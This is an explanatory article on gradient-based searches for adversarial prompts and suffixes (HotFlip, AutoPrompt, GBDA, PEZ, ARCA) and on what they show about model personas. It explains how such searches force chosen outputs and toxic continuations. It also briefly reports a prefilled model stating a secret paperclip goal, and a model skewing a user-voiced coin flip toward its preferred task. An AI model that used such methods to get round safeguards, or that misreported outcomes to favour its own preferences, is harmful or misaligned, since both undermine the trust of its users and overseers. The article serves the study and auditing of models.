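# Gradient-based token search for forcing target behaviors in language models, and what it shows about personas

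## What does it mean to force a string, and what is a persona?

A language model is a program that continues text. It estimates what is likely to come next, and by repeating this step it can write an article, a piece of code or one side of a conversation. In gradient-based token search, a researcher chooses an output in advance, and an algorithm looks for a short input that makes the model produce it. AutoPrompt, ARCA and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) are well-known methods of this kind. The inputs they find often look like gibberish to people, but can make the model produce exactly the chosen words.

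A chat model normally writes as a helpful assistant and keeps this up from one question to the next. If a search makes it write that its name is Edgar and that it hates mornings, the search may have brought out a different character, who would still be called Edgar and hate mornings ten questions later. Or it may have found an input that produces those few words and nothing more. To tell the two apart, we need some idea of how a model comes to write a particular string and what a character in a model could be.

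### Tokens, probabilities and turns

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, word fragments and punctuation marks. At every step the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the text can vary between runs. The chosen token then joins the input, and the model computes the next set of probabilities.

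A chat model works in the same way. Its software wraps the user's message in a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that show whose turn it is, and the model continues the document from the point where the Assistant's turn begins. The model's output depends heavily on this layout. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a plain request for a poem about cats with no template around it. The model continued the text as if the request were a field in the metadata of a programming notebook, rather than writing a poem.

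Anyone who controls the template can also write the start of the model's answer, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there. The text doesn't mark which tokens the model generated and which someone typed, so a model tends to continue a prefilled opening much as it would continue its own.

With only a chat window, a researcher can try prompts and read replies. White-box access also gives them the model's weights and gradients. A gradient measures how a number the model computes would change if its input changed slightly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) makes a similar distinction for safety monitoring, between methods that read a model's outputs and written reasoning and white-box methods that inspect its activations, the internal vectors it computes at each layer and token.

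### The target loss

To force a string, a researcher picks a target string, the exact token sequence the model should output, and adds a suffix, a run of tokens that usually sits after a question or passage and that the search is free to change. The weights stay fixed. The search then needs a number for how close the model is to writing the target string, and the usual choice is the target loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the target string given the prompt. For a prompt x (suffix included) and target tokens y₁ to yₙ, the summed version is

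L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each term assumes the earlier target tokens are already in place. *R2A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to train a model toward a persona. Training lowers the sum by changing the weights, whereas a suffix search changes the prompt.

Take the target string "The answer is seven", and suppose that it makes four tokens with these probabilities:

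| Target token | Probability | Loss (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| answer | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| seven | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The product of the probabilities is 0.324, so the model would write the string about one time in three when sampled. The summed loss is 1.13 and the mean loss per token is 0.28. Over half of the sum comes from the token "is", perhaps because "to" was also a likely next token after "The answer".

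Whether a paper sums or averages the loss over tokens makes a large difference for long targets. A mean loss of 0.28 corresponds to a probability of about a third for a four-token target, but roughly one in 78,000 for a forty-token target.

The loss is also only a loose guide to whether greedy decoding will produce the target string. In the example, greedy decoding does produce the whole string, because no other token can be more probable than one with a probability of one half, though one could tie with it. Suppose instead that the four probabilities are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4, and that another token has a probability of 0.45 in the last position. The summed loss is lower, at 0.95, but greedy decoding gets the last word wrong. Under exact match, which requires the output to equal the target string, the case with the lower loss is a failure. A summed loss below 0.69 does guarantee the target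 string under greedy decoding, because the whole string then has a probability above one half, and so does every token in it.

### Personas

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a persona as "a consistent set of tendencies across responses", such as agreeing with the user or showing empathy. It scores each response between 0 and 1 for how strongly it expresses the persona, then averages over the responses the model might give to one question under a given system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). We can claim that a model has a persona only if this average stays high across many questions, including ones that weren't used to bring the persona out, and across later turns in a conversation.

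Their experiments show that a model can lose much of a persona's original wording and still express the persona in new words. They took an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, which becomes rude when its instructions ask for rudeness, and applied several standard "unlearning" methods, which retrain a model to remove something. With one of these methods, NPO, a measure of how much of the original rude answers the model could still reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042. But a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the rudeness was gone rose only from 5.3 to 8.5.

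NPO did not fully remove the old wording, as the model could still predict 80% of the old tokens when given the ones before them. Another method, GA, did remove it and scored 73.7 for lost rudeness, but its answers rated only 1.1 out of 100 for quality, so the score does not show that the model became polite. The NPO case still shows that a persona can persist after the model stops producing many of the sentences that once came from it. Forcing a string poses the opposite problem, because the model produces the sentence but may not have the persona.

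### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose a hypothesis about where a model's characters come from, called the persona selection model, and credit the idea behind it to earlier writers. In this account, a model learns during pretraining, the first phase of training, to predict text by and about a wide range of people, fictional characters and machines, and it predicts better if it can infer what each would say. Post-training, which turns the predictor into a chat product, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant persona.

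The forum copy of their post, *the persona selection model*, describes this in terms of probability. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas. Each post-training example, a prompt x with a desired reply y, then adds weight to the hypotheses in which the Assistant would answer x with y and reduces the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so the content of a conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context, or that a model always stays in character.

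Much of the support comes from unexpected ways that training generalizes. Marks and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds could then state that the United States has 38 states. This makes sense if the model has concluded from the bird names that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century. In another experiment they cite, a model read many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model replied in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that chat models fine-tuned only on third-person stories absorb traits from human characters who resemble the models.

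*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions corresponding to personality traits, taken from a model's activations at early pretraining checkpoints, still steer the finished chat model toward the same traits when added to its activations. This evidence from inside the model fits the idea that post-training works on characters that were already there. It is weaker evidence that characters explain most of what a chat model does. Marks and colleagues also concede that representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would keep finding them.

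Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered two tasks and a coin flip to decide between them, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed. The model chose the side that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The base model, which has had no post-training, typically stayed near even odds over fifty versions of the test. So the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. On one reading, Marks and colleagues call this leakage from the persona, but the hypothesis has to be rather flexible to explain this result.

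OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests the prediction that training on stories about badly behaved AIs makes for a worse Assistant. Such training did lower alignment in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to vanish after post-training for reasoning. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much current misbehavior to the way training grades hard-to-check tasks, an explanation that relies little on personas. A commenter on *the persona selection model* expects heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) to blur the line between the Assistant and the model until the terminology becomes misleading.

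A different objection accepts that models play characters but denies that the Assistant is just one of them. *role playing vs self modelling* compares a model playing John F. Kennedy with one playing an AI assistant. The first soon meets coding problems and a Python interpreter, and can notice that it knows nearly every common human language, while the second meets roughly what an AI assistant would expect. If training pushes models toward self-descriptions that fit what they encounter, the Assistant should be harder to displace than a role set by a prompt. A prompt that makes a model claim to be someone else would then be weaker evidence that the Assistant is just another character.

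### One string, one response, one persona

A prompt might bring out a string, a whole response or a persona, and success with a string guarantees neither of the others. Zhang and colleagues, who build on the persona selection model, supply a formula that makes the gap visible. They split the probability of an output into two factors, the weight of each persona state z in the current context and the probability of the output once that state is in place. Simplified to a sum, it reads

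P(output | x) = Σ q(z | x) · P(output | x, z), summed over z

They mean this as a description of behavior, not a claim that a model has separate parts for the two factors. Suppose a model gives the Assistant a weight of 0.99 and a character called Edgar 0.01, and that "My name is Edgar" has a probability of 0.001 from the Assistant and 0.9 from Edgar. The string's total probability is then about 0.01. One suffix can raise this to 0.9 by shifting nearly all the weight to Edgar. Another can leave the weights unchanged and get the Assistant to write the sentence with probability 0.9, for instance by setting up something like a copying exercise. Both suffixes give a summed target loss of 0.11.

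A whole response provides more evidence of a persona, but the evidence is still limited. Marks and colleagues prefilled the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4 with half a sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving its goal as making paperclips, the stock goal of rogue AIs in thought experiments, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had instilled such a goal, and conclude that the model drew on a familiar type of fictional character to finish the sentence. The example does not show that the model would have mentioned paperclips again.

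An appendix to *the persona selection model* describes a case where even an honest-looking string could come from either of two personas. In the example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who really does not know, for that one topic. A held-out probe, meaning a question that was not part of the training or search objective, might distinguish them. For example, the model could be asked in the same conversation about an event in 2022, which Alice would know about but Bob would not.

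### Why look for other characters automatically

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant persona accounts for everything a chat model does, and describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth", a popular image of the model as an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own goals. At the other end, the model is like an operating system running a simulation in which only the characters have goals. In between, a simple mechanism might switch among personas and so pursue a goal that no single persona has. They count the notebook reply to the cat-poem request as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because they typically see no more sign of coherent goals in a chat model outside the chat template than in a base model.

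Testing these views requires prompts that make a model shift from the Assistant to something else, but people who write prompts by hand mostly find what they already thought of. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its default persona, which is a reason to expect that more such prompts exist. An automatic search can try many token sequences that no person would write, and with white-box access it can use gradients to choose among them.

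Gradient-based searches have found nonsensical inputs that lead models to do things their training discouraged. Marks and colleagues doubt that these inputs give the model any information about who the Assistant is. They suspect that the inputs exploit bugs in the model, so that it still portrays the Assistant but does so badly, much as a drunk novelist might write a character badly. If so, a strange output under an optimized suffix may reveal a fault in that portrayal rather than a second character.

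The more immediate difficulty is finding an objective that a gradient-based search can use. A persona score of the kind Li and colleagues use requires the model to write complete answers to many questions and a judge to read them. The model picks the tokens in those answers one by one, and gradients can't be computed through these discrete choices. A target string avoids these problems because its loss can be computed directly from the model's own probabilities. This makes the string a convenient substitute for the character, but the objective may be misspecified, because a search can make the string likely without producing the behavior it was meant to capture.

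## How can a gradient guide a search over discrete tokens?

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and we want a 20-token suffix that gives a target string a low loss. There are 32,000²⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible suffixes, too many for any computer to try. Improving a suffix one token at a time is also slow if we test every option. Each of the 20 positions has 31,999 possible replacements, so finding the best single swap takes about 640,000 runs of the model, and a search may need hundreds of swaps.

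Training a model involves far more numbers, often billions of weights, but gradient descent can shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A token search has to replace one whole token with another, such as "seven" with "eight", because the vocabulary has no tokens for the small steps in between.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

A model's first step is to replace each token with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it looks up in a table. From there on the computation is smooth. With white-box access we can therefore compute the gradient of the target loss with respect to the embedding at any position in the suffix. Call the current embedding e, the gradient g and the embedding of a possible replacement e′. The first-order approximation treats the loss as a straight slope around e, which gives

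L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · g

The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the results. Since e and g are the same for every replacement, one gradient is enough to score the whole vocabulary.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to find small edits that make a text classifier fail. The classifier read news stories letter by letter and sorted them by topic. In one example, changing a single letter of the word "mood" switched the classifier's label for a story about the Soweto township's hundredth birthday from world news to science and technology, with the classifier 95% confident in the new label. *HotFlip* chose the swap with the largest estimated increase in the loss on the correct topic, while a search for a target string looks for the largest estimated decrease in the loss on that string.

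HotFlip writes each character as a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 in that character's place. As *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains, looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table. By the chain rule, the one-hot gradient for a token is then its embedding dotted with g. One-hot gradients and embedding gradients therefore rank the swaps identically, although *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) credits embedding gradients with better accuracy.

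Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used the embedding form in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* to search for triggers, short sequences that push a model toward a chosen prediction whatever text follows. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples to make each trigger work on many texts. Scoring the full vocabulary took less compute than one more run of any model they considered. They then used beam search, which keeps several promising triggers and compares their actual losses.

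Some of their triggers were single words. One model had to judge whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Wallace and colleagues took pairs in which the second sentence followed and put "nobody" in front of it, and the model labeled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. They found that such triggers correspond to known biases in the dataset. So a trigger can have the same effect on thousands of texts because the model relies on a crude shortcut.

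### A worked example

In an example with two-dimensional embeddings, the current token is at (1, 0), where the target loss is 2.0 and its gradient is (−0.5, 0.4). The vocabulary has three other tokens, at (2, 0), (1, −1) and (0, 1). Moving to (2, 0) is a step of (1, 0), so the estimated change in loss is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.4 = −0.5. The estimates for (1, −1) and (0, 1) are −0.4 and +0.9.

For exact losses we need to know the true loss everywhere, so let us invent one that has this value and gradient at (1, 0) but curves away from it:

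L(x, y) = 2 − 0.5(x − 1) + 0.4y + 0.4(x − 1)² + 0.1y²

| Replacement | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| (1, −1) | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| (0, 1) | +0.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

The estimate correctly rules out (0, 1), but it puts the other two in the wrong order because the loss curves more sharply toward (2, 0) than toward (1, −1). Both are one unit away from the current token. A search that relied only on the estimate would choose (2, 0) and lower the loss by 0.1. A search that put both tokens in a candidate set and ran the model on each would choose (1, −1) and lower the loss by 0.3.

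The estimate's error depends on the distance moved as well as the direction. Halfway to (2, 0), at (1.5, 0), the estimated loss is 1.75 and the exact loss is 1.85, so the error is 0.1, a quarter of the error at (2, 0). Gradient descent on weights works because it can take short steps like this one. A token search can't take this step because no token has the embedding (1.5, 0).

### How good is the estimate in practice?

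Wu and colleagues kept the steps short in their search for glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model cannot reliably repeat when asked, often because they were rare in its training data. They used the first-order approximation to predict which tokens would make the model's output most uncertain, but applied it only to the 32 nearest neighbors of the current token. When they widened the neighborhood, the search generally found fewer glitch tokens among its first 1,000 picks. They attribute this to the estimate getting worse with distance, which is plausible, but they counted glitch tokens and did not measure the estimate's errors. Glitch tokens also tend to have unusual embeddings, so staying close to one may help for reasons unrelated to the estimate's accuracy.

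Cardoso and colleagues tested the ranking more directly. They wanted short prompts that strongly activate a chosen direction in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Starting from prompts visited during an earlier search, they drew replacement tokens from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest and measured which ones helped. A token near the top was hardly more likely to help than one near the thousandth place, but the largest gains were concentrated at the top. When they drew tokens from the entire vocabulary, better-ranked ones helped more often.

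They also tried tokens that the model itself considered likely in that position. Some of these improved the prompt even though the gradient had ranked them near the bottom of the vocabulary. These low-ranked tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting. So the estimate can narrow 32,000 options to several hundred, but it is poor at choosing among those and misses some good ones, which means a search that tests only the top few candidates depends heavily on luck.

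### AutoPrompt

In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the gradient to propose token swaps and exact evaluation to choose among them. They used this method to study BERT and RoBERTa, two masked language models, which fill in a hidden word, marked with a special mask token, using the text on both sides of it.

For sentiment analysis, the prompt consists of a sentence from a movie review, a few trigger tokens and a mask token for the model to fill in. If the model favors words such as "marvelous", the review counts as positive. The trigger tokens stay the same for every review. The search for them goes as follows:

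1. Set every trigger token to the mask token.
2. Pick one trigger position. Over a batch of labeled reviews, compute the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the embedding at that position.
3. Take the dot product of this gradient with every embedding in the vocabulary, and keep the k tokens with the highest scores as the candidate set. Shin and colleagues used values of k between 10 and 100.
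4. Put each candidate into the prompt in turn, run the model on a separate batch of reviews and keep the token that gives the correct labels the highest probability.
5. Repeat, checking the prompt against held-out reviews after each round, and return the best prompt found along the way.

Step 3 can leave out the old embedding because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order. With k at 100, a swap requires one gradient and 100 test runs per batch, whereas testing the whole vocabulary at a single position would require tens of thousands.

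AutoPrompt's target is a single token, or any of a small set of tokens, and it averages the loss over many inputs. A suffix search that tries to force one long string after one question has a harder target, but the suffix has to work for only that question.

The prompts worked well by the standards of 2020. On a standard test of movie-review sentences, RoBERTa labeled 91.4% correctly with the best AutoPrompt prompt and 85.2% with a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. For BERT, the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. The best prompt for RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review, which a person would be unlikely to write.

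### Did the prompts find knowledge or supply it?

Shin and colleagues were more interested in what a model learns during pretraining than in reviews. In the usual test, which *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) also follows, the model fills in the blank after a prompt such as "Dante was born in". It counts as knowing the fact if the word it gives the highest probability is the correct one, here Florence. AutoPrompt found a separate prompt for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, using facts that did not appear in the test. With these prompts, BERT got 43.3% of the test facts right, compared with 34.1% for the best single prompts from earlier work, which came from mining and paraphrasing text, and 31.1% for handwritten prompts.

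Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. They treated prompting as a lower bound on what a model knows. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so a correct answer must have come from the model. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, because a better prompt might exist. For instance, they had little success on tests of paraphrasing but declined to conclude that BERT doesn't understand paraphrase.

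The lower bound holds only if the prompt itself contributes nothing, and a prompt optimized on a thousand facts might contribute a good deal. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, first checked how well the training facts predict the test facts without any language model. A simple word-counting classifier got 24.6% of the test facts right. It could learn that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. For some relations, always giving the most common answer was enough. A thousand birthplaces show which cities are good guesses, even though learning where Dante was born shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

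Zhong and colleagues then searched for prompts on models that could not know any facts. When they replaced BERT's input embeddings with random ones, AutoPrompt still found prompts that produced some right answers. When they randomized every weight, AutoPrompt got 0%, but they suspect that this model was harder to optimize, since a method that searches over continuous vectors did find prompts that worked on it. On the unmodified BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations produced the relation's most common answer in the training data more than 95% of the time. The prompt for positions that people had held gave "bishop" for every person in the test.

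Zhong and colleagues split the test into easy facts, which the word-counting classifier or a retrained random model could predict from the training facts, and hard facts, which they couldn't. AutoPrompt scored 68.2% on the easy facts, compared with 41.5% for handwritten prompts. On the hard facts, it scored 26.7%, compared with 24.3%. Most of AutoPrompt's advantage comes from facts that the training data could have supplied. BERT may well know many of the easy facts too, so the split doesn't show that the extra answers were all guesses, but it means we can't be sure that a right answer came from the model.

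Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, go further and argue that better prompts are mostly those that fit the test's answers better. On questions about where a person had worked, the phrase "was born in" got 40.25% right, while "used to work in" got 11.01%. The birthplace phrase worked better because it made the model name the kind of cities that filled the answer list. They also hid the subject's name and compared the model's predictions with the distribution of correct answers. On average, AutoPrompt's prompts gave the closest match and handwritten ones the worst, and closer matches went with lower error rates. These are averages over only three kinds of prompt, so the pattern alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with the tests on random models. A later survey, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), still calls it unclear whether optimized prompts leak new knowledge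 into a model, and mentions that some may work better because they resemble the pretraining text more closely.

A search for a persona could have the same problem. AutoPrompt passed a test on facts it had not trained on because the new facts had much the same answers as the old ones. A suffix optimized on twenty questions about Edgar's mornings might pass a test on a new one only because the same grumpy reply fits them all.

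### Searching between the tokens

Another approach is to drop, at least at first, the requirement that the prompt consist of tokens. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors fed to the model in place of token embeddings, and ordinary gradient descent can adjust them freely. Zhong and colleagues scored 48.6% on the fact test this way, compared with 42.2% when they reran AutoPrompt's published prompts.

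But a soft prompt isn't text, and replacing each of its vectors with the nearest token embedding usually ruins it. The nearest tokens also don't explain what the vectors do. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports soft prompts that solve a task with accuracy within 2% of the best, even though their nearest tokens spell out an arbitrary text, such as the definition of a contradictory task.

The two-dimensional example shows why performance drops when we replace an optimized point with a real token. The point (1.5, 0) has an exact loss of 1.85, which is lower than the loss of either token beside it, 2.0 at (1, 0) and 1.9 at (2, 0). An optimizer that can stop between tokens will stop there, and moving to either token then raises the loss.

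Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, reduce this problem by optimizing probabilities. Their method, GBDA, gives each position a row of adjustable scores θ, one for every token in the vocabulary, and turns them into weights:

wⱼ = exp((θⱼ + εⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + εᵥ)/T)

The model receives the average of all token embeddings under these weights. The noise ε follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes the token with the highest total score a random draw from the probabilities that θ defines. When the temperature T is high, the weights spread over many tokens and the loss changes smoothly with θ. As T approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on one token. Gradient descent can adjust θ throughout this range, and the loss can include penalties for clumsy or off-topic text.

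After optimization, GBDA draws real tokens from the learned probabilities. Guo and colleagues warn that some draws fail even when the optimization has succeeded, because the model received mixtures of tokens during optimization. They therefore keep drawing until one works or they reach a limit. In their experiments, any text that the classifier got wrong counted as a success, so many different draws could succeed. Far fewer will succeed if the aim is a particular forty-token string.

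*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, a method that keeps a continuous copy of the prompt. At each step, PEZ finds the real tokens nearest to the copy, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies it to the copy. The copy accumulates these updates from one step to the next.

The gradient at (1, 0) in the example moves the copy to (1.1, −0.08) with a step size of 0.2. A method that replaces the copy with the nearest token after every step returns to (1, 0), computes the same gradient and never leaves. PEZ accumulates the small moves, so after six steps the copy is at (1.6, −0.48) and the nearest token is (2, 0). The gradient at (2, 0) is (0.3, 0.4), which moves the copy to (1.54, −0.56), where the nearest token is (1, −1), the best of the four. One step later the copy is closest to (2, 0) again. It therefore makes sense to record the best real prompt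 along the way, as *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does when it runs PEZ for 3,000 steps to find a text that matches an image.

PEZ still performs worse than a soft prompt. On the movie-review test with GPT-2 Large, an older text-generating model, Wen and colleagues got 93.35% with a soft prompt, about 88% with PEZ, and 80.84% without any learned prompt. When they trained on just four news stories per topic, the soft prompt reached 79.93% and PEZ 74.15%. They found PEZ about level with AutoPrompt on movie reviews, but their version of AutoPrompt snapped to the nearest token after each step and, to save computation, didn't test many candidates. The comparison therefore doesn't show which approach is better.

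Real tokens have the advantage that they can be used with another model, while a soft prompt is tied to the embeddings of the model it came from. When Wen and colleagues transferred prompts from GPT-2 Large to OPT-6.7B, a model almost nine times as large, the PEZ prompts raised accuracy from 58.72% to 72.39%.

A classifier is still useful after a drop of five points, but a suffix that is slightly worse after rounding may get one token of the target string wrong and fail the exact match. Methods that swap real tokens avoid this risk because they measure the loss only on prompts that can be typed in. They can still get stuck where no single swap helps. Even when Cardoso and colleagues ran such a search several times from the same starting prompt, the results typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in ordinary text. ARCA and GCG, which both later outperformed AutoPrompt,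 also use real tokens throughout and differ mainly in which swaps they test.

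## How does ARCA search for prompts and outputs together?

AutoPrompt needs the right answers before it can search for a prompt, and someone checking a model for failures often doesn't have them. They may worry, for instance, that the model will switch languages halfway through a sentence, without knowing which words it would switch to. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), which can search for the prompt and the output at the same time. ARCA was designed for auditing, which means looking for a model's failures before release, including some that are too rare to turn up in ordinary tests and too strange for people to think of.

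### From a constraint to a score

The auditor first writes a function φ(x, o) that scores a prompt x and an output o together. If the aim is a particular senator's name, φ is 1 when o is that name and 0 otherwise. If the aim is a French prompt that the model continues in English, φ adds a score for how French x is to a score for how English o is. The problem is then to

maximize φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o

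where f(x) is the text that the model produces from x under greedy decoding. Without the constraint, any French words paired with any English words would do, even if the model would never continue one with the other.

Since gradients can't be computed through greedy decoding, Jones and colleagues replace the constraint with a second term in the score:

maximize φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The new term is the negative of the summed target loss, weighted by λ. Unlike the earlier methods, ARCA can change the target string o as well as the prompt during the search.

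If p(o | x) is above 0.5, greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce o, because every token in o then also has a probability above 0.5. But greedy decoding often produces o at much lower probabilities. For example, if o has ten tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, p(o | x) is only about 0.006, but greedy decoding still produces all ten because no other token can have a probability above 0.4 at any step. ARCA checks the constraint directly as it searches, and stops when greedy decoding produces exactly o and φ is high enough.

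Because ARCA can change the output as well as the prompt, it can move the output directly toward what φ rewards while looking for a prompt that produces it. A simpler search would change only the prompt and score whatever the model writes, but for a rare behavior nearly every prompt would score badly, leaving the search with little to guide it. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) later found something similar in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, where they trained a model to write prompts. Training it directly on a judge's score for the replies worked significantly worse than first finding a reply that the judge accepted and then a prompt for that reply.

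### Choosing the next token

ARCA changes one token at a time and keeps the rest fixed. It goes through the prompt, then the output, then starts again. Like AutoPrompt, it ranks the vocabulary with an estimate that takes little compute, then tests the top candidates exactly. But AutoPrompt's estimate works badly for tokens in the output.

An output token affects log p(o | x) in two ways. Its own probability given the preceding tokens contributes to the total, and as an input it changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding captures only the second effect, because the embedding is used only when the token is an input. Nothing follows the last output token, so its gradient is exactly zero, no matter how probable the token is.

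ARCA gets around this by splitting the log-probability. With a candidate token v in position i of the output, it equals

log p(o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(oᵢ₊₁ … oₙ | x, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁, v)

One run of the model gives the first part exactly for every v, because the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Computing the second part exactly would need a separate run for each v, so ARCA estimates it with a first-order approximation.

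Suppose the output has two tokens, the second is currently "York", and ARCA is choosing the first. The probabilities here are invented:

| First token | Its probability | Probability of "York" after it | Sum of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.4 | 0.001 | −7.8 |
| New | 0.1 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Alvin | 0.0001 | 0.6 | −9.7 |

A gradient captures only the third column, so even a perfect gradient estimate would favor "Alvin" (Alvin York was an American soldier in the First World War). The first part, which is exact, would favor "the" on its own, and the two parts together favor "New". Prompt tokens have no exact part, because the whole output comes after them.

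ARCA also computes its gradients in a different place. AutoPrompt uses the gradient at the current token, whereas ARCA puts k random tokens into the position in turn, computes the gradient gⱼ at each, and averages them. The estimated part of the score for a candidate with embedding e is then, up to a constant,

e · (g₁ + … + gₖ)/k

Jones and colleagues used 32 random tokens, which the model can process as one batch. They suggest that averaging over them makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate far from the current token.

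The two-dimensional example from the last section shows how averaging can help. The gradient at the current token, (1, 0), wrongly ranked (2, 0) ahead of (1, −1). If the random tokens are (2, 0) and (1, −1), the average gradient is (−0.1, 0.3), which ranks all four tokens in the order of their exact losses. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (−0.9, 0.5), which again ranks (2, 0) ahead of (1, −1). Because averaging doesn't always improve the ranking, ARCA still computes the exact losses of 32 candidates at each step.

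### Results with a fixed output

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both were fairly small even then, and neither had the post-training that gives a chat model its Assistant persona. In the first experiments, they fixed the output and varied only the prompt. The exact part of the score makes no difference when the output is fixed, so ARCA's advantage over AutoPrompt came from averaging gradients.

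The target outputs were 992 toxic online comments of one to three tokens. The prompts had two to eight tokens and could not share words with the output, which ruled out copying. On three-token outputs, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because some outputs may have no prompt that produces them under greedy decoding. Jones and colleagues therefore also calculated a normalized success rate, which counts only outputs that at least one run of any method produced. For three-token outputs on GPT-2, the normalized rate was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt, and 4% for GBDA, which optimizes probabilities over tokens. This rate also excludes outputs that have a working prompt but that no run produced, so ARCA's success rate on all achievable outputs could be below 58%.

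A second test used the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. One version allowed any token in the prompts, and the other allowed only lowercase tokens, because many nonsensical results were lists of capitalized words.

| Model and allowed prompts | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any tokens | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58% | 50% |
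| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never got above 5%.

Some of the prompts are easy to understand. GPT-2 continued "Obama challenger" with "Mitt Romney", "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", who had left that office in 2019, and "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas. A person might well type these prompts, so the mistakes could matter in ordinary use. "Russia USPS chairman", which led to "Ed Markey", is harder to interpret. ARCA kept those words because they made the name likely, and they aren't evidence that GPT-2 associates Markey with Russia or the postal service in any other context.

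### Searching for a property of the output

In the joint tasks, the auditor specifies the kind of output to look for but not its exact words. Jones and colleagues searched for harmless prompts with toxic continuations, and for French or German prompts with English continuations. AutoPrompt never succeeded at either task. ARCA reliably found toxic continuations on both models, for every combination of lengths they tried. It also found some language switches on GPT-2, but failed more often on that task. Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's advantage to the part of its score that it computes exactly. When AutoPrompt picks an output token, it can't account for how likely the model is to generate that token after the preceding ones. It chooses the last token using only φ, so it may propose very English words that the model would never put there.

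To search for text with a property such as toxicity, the optimizer needs a way to measure that property. The obvious choice is a neural classifier that reads the whole text, but when Jones and colleagues used such classifiers in the objective, the optimizer returned text that fooled the classifier without showing the behavior they wanted. They mention this only briefly, so it isn't clear how often it happened.

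Their solution was to score each token separately. They took the probability p(t) that a classifier gave for each single token t being toxic, and defined

φ(x, o) = Σ log(1 − p(xᵢ)) + Σ log p(oᵢ)

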